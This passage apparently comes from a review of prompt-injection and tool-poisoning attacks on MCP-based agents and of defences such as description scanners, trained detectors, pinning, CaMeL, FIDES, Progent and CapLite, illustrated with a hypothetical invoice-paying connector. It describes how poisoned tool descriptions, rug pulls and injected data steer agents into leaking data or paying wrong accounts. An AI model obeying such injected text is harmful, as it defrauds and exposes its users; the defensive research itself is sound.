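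Nobody in the chain seems eager to check tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP development kit said the host should review tool calls. LangChain called its library "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, said they treat MCP servers as trusted. That is defensible for a server the firm runs itself, but it leaves the user of a third-party invoicing connector with only the model's training as protection. Rostamzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mapped existing defences to the parts of MCP. Most protect individual tools, and few protect the host, the connection or the supply chain through which servers are distributed.

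### When the test condition decides the result

All these success rates depend on how the researchers judged whether an attack had worked. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier experiment and found its grading was circular. They had given four small open models three versions of the same tools: one clean, one with poisoned descriptions, and one with a poisoned general summary of what the tools could do. Attacks appeared to succeed with both poisoned versions and never with the clean one.

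The grading program received a flag that could be set only when the definitions were poisoned. If the flag was set and the agent had used at least two tools, the program could record a successful attack, even when the user's task required those tools. With clean definitions, the program counted the same behaviour as benign and could never record a successful attack.

Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple test for this fault. Let B be the record of what the agent did, T the test condition, and f the grading rule. For any two conditions T₀ and T₁, the grade should satisfy

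f(B, T₀) = f(B, T₁)

The tester takes a finished run, changes only the label of its condition and grades it again. If the grade changes, the grading rule depends on the label. A rule that passes this test could still be wrong about which actions the user had authorised.

They then regraded every run without knowing which condition it came from. Of the 70 cases originally labelled as successful attacks or hijacking attempts, the agent had done what the user asked in 58, and another ten were invalid outputs. The regraded experiment contained three genuine leaks of protected data and one unauthorised message. All four came from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with poisoned definitions. Three leaks are too few to estimate a success rate.

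The audit found two other problems. The experiment had 10,200 runs but only 180 distinct requests, and the models were set to give the same output every time, so the repetitions added no evidence. The runs labelled as having a defence were identical to those without one because the defence had never been switched on, so any effect attributed to it would have been false.

The cross-framework study is less prone to this fault because it grades recorded calls and network requests. In COPEX, a language model judged 15 of the 25 attack types, using a description of what each attack was meant to achieve. Giving that judge some runs with clean definitions would show how often it reports an attack that didn't happen.

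### Scanning definitions at registration

The most direct defence is to scan each tool definition when the connector registers it, before the model reads it. This assumes that a poisoned definition looks different from a harmless one, and that the definition won't change after the scan.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner of this kind that flagged descriptions containing instruction-like patterns, encoded text or more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios, all because of the instruction-like patterns. The other 25 phrased the attack as a policy, used another language or invisible characters, or put the attack somewhere other than the description.

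The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions from ten public servers (7.2%). Six of the nine only directed the model to a related tool instead, which is useful advice in a description. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) collected 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, or about nine tools each. If every server had nine tools and errors were independent, about half of honest servers would have at least one flagged description (1 − 0.928⁹). The true share is probably lower, because tools that refer to one another tend to be on the same server. But a user who sees warnings that often will learn to dismiss them.

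A language model can replace the fixed patterns. In COPEX's defence experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the user's request, every tool definition at registration and every tool result. This cut mean attack success across eight attacks and four agent models from 80.6% to 41.2%, but did little against poisoned descriptions.

| Attack | No scanning | Definitions and results scanned | User's request scanned as well |
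|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency injection | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Parameter poisoning | 55% | 50% | 60% |
| Configuration drift | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Schema does not match the tool | 85% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is an average over only 20 runs, so the small differences in the first two rows aren't meaningful. The guard apparently accepted most of the poisoned descriptions it read. The last row is suspicious because that attack also fell to 0% when the guard read only the user's request, which doesn't contain the schema. Birhan and colleagues count a blocked request as a failed attack, so the guard seems to have stopped the whole task. The experiment included no benign tasks, so we can't tell how many legitimate requests the guard would also stop.

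The guard checks definitions only at registration and doesn't rescan them if they change. A scanner can also miss a vulnerable server because of the language it is written in. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a scanner that examines a server's code. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, its static analysis caught both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, which it couldn't parse properly. Running the servers and watching their behaviour exposed all nine. The scanner also flagged 367 of 491 poisoned samples from MCPTox (74.7%), but that rate doesn't show how many harmless tools it would flag.

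Some risks don't appear in any single tool definition. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) looked for common mistakes that MCP server developers make. They detected four kinds, including overly permissive parameters, from descriptions, schemas and other static information, with an F1 of 0.727. Detecting that one tool's output had flowed into another tool required a record of the agent's calls. A scan of the invoicing server could find that `pay_invoice` accepts any account number, but not that the assistant later copied one from an e-mail.

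Descriptions can also help a defender find weak points in benign servers. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) presents a system that reads only the descriptions of 20 popular servers and predicts where untrusted content could flow into a sensitive action. The system doesn't help against poisoned descriptions, because it has to assume that the descriptions are accurate.

### Detectors trained on tool descriptions

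A classifier trained on poisoned descriptions might do better than a list of patterns. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers: BERT (a small pretrained language model), a support vector classifier based on word frequencies, and a recurrent neural network. All three correctly classified every description in the 10% held out for testing, 48 malicious and 94 benign. Cisco's published detection rules, used unmodified, caught 10 of the 48 malicious descriptions and wrongly flagged 6 of the 94 benign ones.

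A perfect score from three such different methods suggests that the test was easy, as Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge. The malicious descriptions all came from MCPTox, where language models wrote them from three templates, while the benign ones all came from public code repositories. A classifier could score perfectly by recognising which collection a description came from, the same kind of shortcut that Fomin found in detectors for other text. The words that the BERT classifier most strongly associated with attacks included "must", "should" and "will", which honest developers also use when explaining how to call a tool.

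The split was also by description rather than by server, so descriptions written for the same server could appear in both training and testing. Someone installing a connector needs to know how well the detector works on servers that were not in its training data, and published results on this seem scarce. A good test would hold out whole servers and include each tool twice, once with its honest description and once with a poisoned version in a similar style, so that the detector could not tell them apart by recognising the source.

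The closest available evidence comes from defences that weren't trained on MCP descriptions from particular servers. Cisco's rules caught 21% of the MCPTox descriptions, and Shaikh and Montaruli's patterns rejected 44% of their scenarios. COPEX's guard model received no description of the individual attack types and had little effect on the two types that work through poisoned descriptions. The tests used different attacks, so their results can't be ranked, but none is close to 100%. A trained detector may well do better than any of these defences on new servers, but the perfect score isn't evidence that it will.

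### Pinning and signing definitions

Pinning is meant to stop rug pulls. When the user approves the connector, the client stores a short code, called a hash, for each tool definition. The hash changes if any character of the definition does. Each time the client fetches the tool list, it computes the hashes again and blocks any tool whose hash has changed until someone has reviewed the change. Invariant Labs recommended pinning in its original disclosure, but Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compares successive versions of a description.

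A pin needs to cover everything the model reads. A hash of the description alone would not change if an attacker edited the tool's annotations, which are optional notes on its behaviour. In the cross-framework study, instructions hidden in annotations worked 24.3% of the time, nearly as often as those in descriptions. The client also has to keep its hashes between sessions. The frameworks in that study fetch the tool list at most once per session, so without saved hashes they would have nothing to compare it with.

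If `list_invoices` was already poisoned when the user installed it, pinning preserves the poisoned description. Pinning also covers only the text. The rug pull in COPEX changes what a tool does, and a server can do that without changing the definition. Honest developers update their tools too, so each improvement to the invoicing service would bring another approval request, and the user might stop reading them.

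Signing, by contrast, lets the client check who wrote a definition and whether anyone has altered it since. The developer signs the definition with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. This should help against anyone who edits definitions in transit, and against a look-alike server if the client knows which key belongs to the real invoicing company.

A signature doesn't show that the definition is harmless, because a malicious developer can validly sign a poisoned description. Signing can weaken the protection against rug pulls if the client accepts any update with a valid signature, because the developer who changes the definition can also sign the new version. Partly for this reason, ETDI, a proposal that Huang and colleagues describe as a defence against both impersonation and rug pulls, combines authenticated definitions with access rules. For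 the invoicing connector, it is sensible to check the signature, pin the version the user approved, and ask again when the definition changes, though someone still has to read the first version.

### Limits on resource use across servers

An agent with several connectors can also cause trouble by making excessive requests, either because an attacker prompts them or because the user asks for too much. A gateway between the agent and its servers can cap these requests, but servers often name the same parameter differently. The maximum number of results might be `limit` on one server, `maxResults` on another and `count` on a third.

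*AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) uses a language model to translate tool definitions into common names, so that one rule can cover many tools. The model reads each definition in advance and records what kind of data the tool handles, what it does, and which parameters could cause an overload. A gateway then checks each call against limits set by load testing. In a trial with 200 simultaneous users each requesting 1,000 images, 196 requests failed without AEGIS and none with it.

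AEGIS depends on the definition describing the tool truthfully. A poisoned or careless definition could give a parameter a misleading name and lead AEGIS to apply the wrong limit, or none. AEGIS also makes mistakes with truthful definitions. It identified the type of operation correctly 97.4% of the time in a test on 937 tools from 56 servers, but matched parameter names exactly only 83.2% of the time. The hints in the model's instructions came from the same 937 tools, so accuracy on a new server could be lower.

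AEGIS automatically analyses new servers when they register with the gateway, but calls to tools it hasn't yet analysed bypass its limits. The limits restrict resource use and don't check what a call is for, so AEGIS would allow a single payment to the wrong account, which uses almost no resources.

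## Privilege separation and information-flow tracking

Detectors, trained models and description scanners all have to distinguish injections from legitimate text. Structural defences avoid that problem by limiting what an agent can do once untrusted text is involved. They should in principle work as well on an invoice as on an e-mail, but they require a lot of information about each tool.

### The argument for structural defence

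The case for this approach rests on three premises:

1. An injection does harm only if the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending a message or paying a bill.
2. Ordinary code can decide which actions the agent may take.
3. Untrusted text can't influence that decision.

If all three are true, the defence doesn't depend on recognising the injection or on having seen the tool or the attack's wording before. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action.

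### Harm through the answer

Some injections do harm without a tool call, through the answer the assistant shows its user. A link or image address in the answer can carry private data to an outside server. Willison (2023) notes in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that an image sends the data as soon as the application displays it. An application can prevent such leaks by allowing only approved addresses, but it is harder to stop the answer from misleading the user. If an injection makes the assistant's summary falsely report that a supplier has moved banks, the user may update the supplier's record by hand.

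Most structural defences don't cover attacks that only change the text of the agent's answer. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that Google DeepMind's CaMeL, perhaps the best-known structural design, explicitly excludes them. In AgentDojo, one of the attacker's goals is only to get a sentence into the final answer. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) present a structural defence for small models in *CapLite*. They left the 20 cases with that goal out of their attack success rate because their defence doesn't address them.

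*SPA* (2026) treats the screen as a destination to protect and applies the same checks to displayed text as to tool inputs. This can keep secret or untrusted text off the screen. But a user who asks for a summary of a stranger's e-mail wants to see untrusted text, so the policy has to allow some of it.

It is also easy to misjudge which actions are consequential. Fetching a web page, for example, can leak data through the address requested. Xu and colleagues ran attacks that asked agents to fetch an attacker's address with a read-only tool. The attacks succeeded in 85 of 168 runs without a defence, in 69 with IPIGuard, which keeps a list of permitted read-only tools, and in none with CaMeL.

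### Actions that code can check

Code can check a call to `pay_invoice` because a rule can examine the call's name, amount and account number. Other actions contain much less information for a rule to examine. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a mouse click has no meaning unless you know what is on the screen.

A shell command is also hard to check, since one string can do almost anything. *INFUSE* reports tests of Progent and CaMeL adapted to shell agents, with five models and 200 attacked cases for each pairing of defence and model. In nine of the ten pairings, the confidence interval for attack success overlapped that of the undefended agent. The finding applies only to these adaptations, but it shows that a structural defence can lose its protection when the tool interface changes.

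According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), designs that plan before they act have so far been applied only to small sets of well-defined tools whose side effects are known in advance. The invoicing connector fits that description fairly well, but a database connector whose only tool runs any query would not.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The simplest way to stop untrusted text from influencing an action is to remove the tools for that action before the agent reads the text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses this defence, with proofs checked by computer. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same fixed plan but never obeys untrusted text. An injection causes a leak if it makes the agent disclose something the reference agent would not.

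Dongol proves that an injection adds no leak, whatever the plan, if, no later than the first untrusted read, a monitor permanently revokes every tool the injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It covers only leaks, not harmful actions that disclose nothing. The method also doesn't work for paying invoices, because the assistant has to read an invoice before paying it, and by then the monitor has revoked the payment tool.

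Willison's dual-model pattern lets the agent keep its tools. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. To summarise an e-mail, they work as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest e-mail. The controller fetches it and stores it in a variable, `$VAR1`.
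2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`, of which it knows only the name.
3. The controller gives the e-mail to the quarantined model and stores its summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user sees the summary.

An instruction in the e-mail can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which chooses the tools. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories and the controller confirms that the answer is one of them before passing it on. He called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated and worse to use, and because a single mistake that exposes the privileged model to untrusted text would undo the protection. The design also fails if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request.

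Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place this design among six patterns.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of calls before reading any results | Values passed to the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for that document |
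| Dual model | A privileged model handles untrusted data only by reference | The contents of variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before reading any results | Data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model replies | The action chosen before the removal |

In the map-reduce example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among some files and e-mail them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can at most get a malicious file included in the e-mail, which they could also have done by sending a real invoice.

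*IPIGuard* (2025) represents the plan as a graph that shows which tool calls depend on the results of others, and it restricts new calls once the agent starts reading. In all the planning patterns, however, an injection can change a value passed to a call without changing the sequence of calls.

### CaMeL

Passing a tool the wrong value can be as harmful as calling the wrong tool. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the flaw that DeepMind's researchers found in his pattern. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to extract the address and send the document, but an injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead.

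CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. Its planner, the privileged model, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The tags record a value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their tags.

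*MetaPI* (2026) tests CaMeL with a policy engine that allows every call, so the only protection comes from planning in advance. Two results for "CaMeL" can therefore describe quite different levels of protection. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL with its policies in place completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used two to three times as many tokens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the gap in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

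Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL on 15 open models and counted 20 successful attacks in 13,935 attempts. This is an excellent result, but they used policies that CaMeL's developers had already written for AgentDojo's tools, so it is weak evidence of how well CaMeL would protect a new connector that has no policies yet.

### An invoice in CaMeL

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay everything due this week. The planner sees that request and the tool definitions, but no invoices. It might write this program, simplified here:

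```python
for item in list_invoices(status="open"):
    invoice = get_invoice(item.id)
    details = query_quarantined_llm(
        f"Extract the payment details from {invoice}",
        output_schema=PaymentDetails,
    )
    if details.due_date <= end_of_week:
        pay_invoice(item.id, details.amount, details.account)
```

The quarantined model reads each invoice, including the supplier's free-text note, and returns a due date, an amount and an account number. An instruction in the note can't make the assistant send an e-mail or change a supplier's record, because the program contains no such call, but the instruction can still alter all three values. The interpreter tags them as derived from `get_invoice`, whose output an outsider can write.

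The account number is checked just before `pay_invoice` runs. A policy that required it to come from the user or the firm's supplier records would stop a fraudulent payment, but it would also block every honest payment in this program, since all the account numbers come from invoices. A more practical policy would compare the number on the invoice with the one in the firm's records for that supplier. If they match, the payment goes ahead; otherwise, the user has to approve it. Willison describes a similar rule for e-mail, in which the assistant can write to known addresses but needs approval for others.

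The policy also has to identify the supplier reliably. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied injections that contain no instructions, only false data that a model mistakes for trusted data such as a sender's name. Injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the leading agent defences they tested, but false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. It is therefore safer for code to read the supplier's identity from a field that the invoicing service fills in than for the quarantined model to extract it from the whole invoice.

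The amount is harder to check. Nikolaou and colleagues give this as an example of a rule for payments:

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means that the rule holds at every point of every possible run, and "tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks such rules before the program calls any tools. An invoice amount always comes from the supplier, an untrusted source, so this rule would reject the whole plan. The firm would have to compare amounts with its purchase orders, set a limit, or ask the user.

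If the user has to approve a payment, the approval should cover the exact account and amount. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the approval permits any message, so an injected call can use that approval to send private data. Limiting the approval to the exact message closes that leak, although an attacker who can observe timing may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text.

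The supplier also controls the due date, and so can influence whether the program pays the invoice this week. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this kind of attack branch steering, because the attacker uses a branch already in the approved plan. CaMeL can apply the tags on a condition to the calls that depend on it. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocks an e-mail because the decision to send it depends on a secret account balance. An equally strict rule about untrusted data would block every payment here, since each one depends on a supplier's due date.

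`update_supplier` needs a policy too, even though this program never calls it. If the user later asks the assistant to update supplier details from an e-mail, a false account number could enter the records that the payment policy relies on.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which also tracks where data came from. Its agent chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, rather than having to write a whole program in advance, and FIDES hides untrusted results from it.

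FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, FIDES joins the labels (written ⊔). The result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read it. For example, if the owner and the accountant may read an invoice, and the owner and Dana may read an e-mail, only the owner may read a summary of both.

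FIDES can enforce two basic policies. A consequential call to a tool f with arguments 1 to n goes ahead only if

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ is trusted

where ℓ_f is the label of the context in which the model chose the tool and ℓᵢ is the label of argument i. The other policy protects confidentiality. If S is the set of people who may read an argument and R is the set of people who can read the channel it goes to, the call needs R ⊆ S, so nobody receives data they may not read. A developer can relax the integrity policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body.

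In an ordinary agent, a single untrusted e-mail in the context would make ℓ_f untrusted and block every later consequential call. FIDES prevents this by storing a result in a variable whenever adding it to the context would change the context's label. It can do this field by field, so the planner's context might contain an invoice's identifier but only a variable name for the supplier's note. The planner can then query a quarantined model for information from the note, which is returned in a fixed format.

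With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With the policy checks turned off, attacks succeeded against every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed more tasks than a basic planner, on average 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, because hiding untrusted data let it make calls that the basic planner could not. FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, so an attacker who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something from its choices.

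### Restricted data types

A fully isolated planner can't make decisions that depend on the content of untrusted data. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model pass the planner only integers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list written in advance. None of these can contain a sentence, so they can't carry a new instruction. Many values together might encode an instruction, so the design also limits the length of lists.

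Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent that judges products by their reviews. The quarantined model turns each review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner uses the numbers but never reads the reviews. The researchers built similar agents for scheduling meetings and fixing software bugs, and attack success fell to zero in all three case studies.

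This prevents new instructions but not false information, which is outside the threat model. A dishonest review can still earn a high score. The limitation matters more for payments, because a fraudulent account number may be a valid whole number. It would be safer to have the quarantined model choose a supplier from the firm's own list and let code look up the account. An attacker might still get the wrong supplier paid, but could not introduce a new account.

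FIDES labels also include a value's type, ranking true-or-false values lowest, then choices from a list, then free text. A policy could make an exception for an untrusted yes-or-no answer, letting it influence a consequential action because it carries only one bit of information. That bit can still matter a great deal if it determines whether a payment is made. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that FIDES's own evaluation never used this exception.

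### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach that needs no labels and no second model to read data. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A rule for the invoicing connector might allow `pay_invoice` only when the account is on a list of known accounts and the amount is below a limit.

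Few fixed policies suit every task, so Progent has a language model write the initial policy from the user's request and propose changes as results arrive. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy with the current one. Progent automatically applies changes that allow no new calls. Changes that allow new calls need approval. Developers can leave that decision to a person, or set Progent to always refuse or always grant approval. In AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

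On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. But it only partly meets the premise about influence, because the model that proposes policy changes reads tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an injection could cause this model to loosen the policy. The solver would flag the change, but that helps only if the approver refuses it. If an agent approves every change automatically, it again depends on a model recognising the attack.

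Progent also can't determine where a value came from. If the rule allows any known account, it would also allow another supplier's account named in a note. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this information is hard to add from outside the agent, because a monitor that has access only to tool calls and results can't determine how the model arrived at a value.

### What a new tool needs

None of these designs needs examples of attacks on the invoicing connector. They do need information that its schema doesn't contain.

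| Design | Untrusted results | Sensitive arguments | Allowed flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual model | Which results must stay in variables | No check | Fixed categories the planner may see |
| Plan-then-execute | No labels | Fixed by the plan where known in advance | Results into any value the plan leaves open |
| CaMeL | Sources and permitted readers of each result | A policy function for each consequential tool | Rules in the policy functions |
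| FIDES | Trust and reader labels for each result or field | Which tools are consequential and which arguments may be untrusted | Who can read each output channel |
| Progent | No labels | Conditions on the values in each rule | No tracking of origins |
| Restricted types | Which content the quarantined model reads | No check | Types, ranges and choices for each value |

For the connector, someone has to record that suppliers write the notes, amounts, due dates and bank details, that the invoicing service assigns the invoice identifiers, and that `pay_invoice` and `update_supplier` are consequential. Xu and colleagues usefully suggest that an argument is sensitive if it determines whom or what the action affects. By that test, the invoice, amount and account are sensitive. The firm must also decide whether invoice details may be e-mailed, and to whom.

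Structural defences therefore depend on specifying unseen tools rather than on recognising attacks on them. This is an improvement because an accurate specification of `pay_invoice` stays valid when attackers change their wording. But somebody has to specify every tool correctly, and several of these systems leave part of that work to the agent's own model.

When a new connector lacks a rule or label, the defence's default matters a great deal. Progent blocks any tool that has no rule, so a missing rule prevents the user's task from being completed. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a forgotten label can create a security hole. *APPA* (2026) offers a compromise that marks data from an unlabelled tool as unresolved until a later step assigns it a label, within a limit declared in advance.

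The designs also generally trust the tool definitions. Costa and colleagues and Xu and colleagues state this assumption, and Dongol leaves tool poisoning out of scope. A third-party connector may violate the assumption, which matters because the planner has to read a tool's description to write its plan. CaMeLoT trusts values that the planner writes directly into the program, so a poisoned description that influenced those values could defeat the tracking. A policy that compares account numbers with the firm's own records would still help, provided the firm, not the connector's developer, wrote the policy.

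### Adaptive testing

Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in structural defences is premature because developers have mostly tested them against fixed attacks. Developers once tested detectors and trained models the same way, and adaptive attackers later defeated them. CaMeL's own developers had demonstrated two side channels, which leak information indirectly despite the policy. Narisetty and colleagues are criticising an approach that their own company uses to build agent security tools.

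They tested Progent themselves with Qwen2.5-7B on part of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate was 25.8% without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. When they reworded the attack to persuade the policy-writing model that the harmful action was legitimate, the rate was 2.6%. This is only mildly reassuring, because they used one handwritten attack and eight user tasks from each of three applications, and the new wording may have been less effective on the agent itself.

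Progent's developers had already run adaptive attacks on their own policy updates and reported success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2%. Progent also held up against Ma and colleagues' automated adaptive attacker.

Supporters of structural defences can also reply that an adaptive attacker gains little by rewording an injection if the agent's safety doesn't depend on the model ignoring it. Xu and colleagues make this argument for CapLite, and proofs like Dongol's cover every wording, provided their assumptions hold. An attacker would do better to look for a wrong label, a loose rule or a user who approves too readily. For example, Xu and colleagues planted false records that matched the description in a user's request. These attacks succeeded in 49 of 104 runs without a defence, 32 with Progent and 2 with CaMeL.

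*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) directly compares correct policies with policies chosen by a language model. It tests CoDA, a policy-enforcing defence for agents built on diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole draft. An adaptive attacker who knew about the defence never succeeded when CoDA had the correct policies. When a language model chose the policies, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the other three applications.

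## Where the policy for a new tool comes from

The missing policy entry for `pay_invoice` could come from a person, the agent's own model, another model that answers narrow questions about the tool or the call, or a set of fixed rules applied to the schema. All four make mistakes, and the risk to the user's money depends on whether a mistake lets an attack through or only blocks a legitimate task.

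### A person

CaMeL's results on AgentDojo showed that good hand-written policies work very well. But security researchers wrote CaMeL's policies, and they knew all 74 tools in advance.

Ordinary users seem to do worse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that policies written by users blocked less overreach than both baselines in the study. They led to fewer permission prompts than having a person approve calls at run time, but did not reliably reduce the total time users spent intervening. One difficulty is that a tool's name may not make its consequences clear. Approving each call separately is also a problem, because users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, as Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) note in *ToolFence*.

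### The agent's own model

In several defences, the agent's model writes the restrictions for each task, so a human doesn't have to. In Progent, the model writes a permission policy. In IPIGuard, it draws up a graph of expected calls. In DRIFT, it writes an expected sequence of calls and a checklist of argument values, and a validator compares the agent's later calls with both. In CaMeL, the model writes the program but not the policies that check it.

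In November 2026, Xu and colleagues tested how well this works when the model is small. They ran all four defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, and used the same model in every role. They also tested their own design, CapLite, which takes its policy from fixed rules. Every model faced the same fixed AgentDojo attack in 929 cases.

| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per run |
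|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A permission policy | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned calls | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | Expected calls and argument values | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A list of calls for code to check | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

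Attacks got past Progent on 14 of the 15 models, past IPIGuard on 13 and past DRIFT on 11. The four models on which no attack got past DRIFT completed less than 10% of their tasks, so they were safe mainly because they did very little. Progent's policies were also too strict in places. Depending on the model, they blocked between 25% and 77% of the write calls the agent attempted under attack, and the task completion rate fell by about 16 percentage points even without an attack.

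CaMeL instead failed by not producing a program that could run. This happened in more than 15% of runs on eight models, and in 68% of runs on Granite-4.2-8B. A broken program leaves the user's task unfinished but makes no payments, whereas a bad permission policy can allow a payment that should have been blocked.

Within the Qwen3 family, the larger model did not appear to write better policies. Successful attacks against Progent rose from 28 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 132 on the 32-billion one. The larger model was also much easier to attack without a defence (278 successes against 63), so Progent reduced successful attacks by a little over half in both cases. These results don't show how a leading commercial model would do. Progent's developers reported an attack success rate of 1.0% on AgentDojo, against 4.9% here.

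There is some evidence that defences can fail on stronger models when the attacker leaves the choice of tool alone and changes only a value passed to it. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 144 cases of this kind on top of AgentDojo, such as a transfer to the wrong account. With GPT-4o as the agent, these attacks succeeded 57.6% of the time without a defence, 67.4% with IPIGuard, 37.5% with DRIFT and 2.1% with CaMeL. IPIGuard's graph restricts which tools run but doesn't restrict every value they receive.

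DRIFT does check values, but its model has to predict them before it has read anything. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks the agent to send a summary back to Lily, who had e-mailed a document. DRIFT's checklist contained a made-up address for her. When the agent found Lily's real address in her e-mail, DRIFT rejected it because it didn't match the made-up one.

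### CapLite's fixed rules

CapLite doesn't let a model decide what is allowed. Its policy comes from the tool's name, description and parameter schema, which any connector supplies, and it works as follows:

1. Code sorts each tool by the first verb in its name and the first verb in its description. If both are on a list of reading verbs, such as "get" and "search", the tool is read-only. If either is on a list of effect verbs, such as "send" and "pay", it is a write tool. CapLite refuses to run any other tool.
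2. Code sorts the arguments of each write tool. Names such as `body`, `message` and `note` mark free text, names containing "date", "time" or "day" mark times, and on-off switches and fixed lists of options count as controls. Every other argument is an authority field, meaning that it decides whom or what the call affects.
3. The model reads the user's request and the tool documentation, and commits to at most ten calls. It can leave a placeholder for a value it has yet to look up.
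4. The model makes read-only calls. Code extracts possible values from the results, and the model can only choose among them.
5. Before each write, code checks every authority value against the request.

The last step uses a set G(q), which contains the e-mail addresses, account numbers, web addresses, dates, quoted strings and numbers in the request q, along with every run of up to eight tokens. An authority value v passes only if

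v ∈ G(q), or the user has confirmed v

The match has to be exact, so a request that mentions 100 does not authorise a payment of 1. If the rules have sorted the tool and its arguments correctly, the steps together guarantee that injected text, however it is worded, can't add a write call or change one to use a recipient, amount or object that the user neither stated nor confirmed.

The zero in the table is therefore expected from the design, and the experiment mainly tests whether the software works as intended. An audit that recomputed the policy from the logs of 25,452 runs found no violations. The guarantee doesn't cover message text, times, or the agent's final answer.

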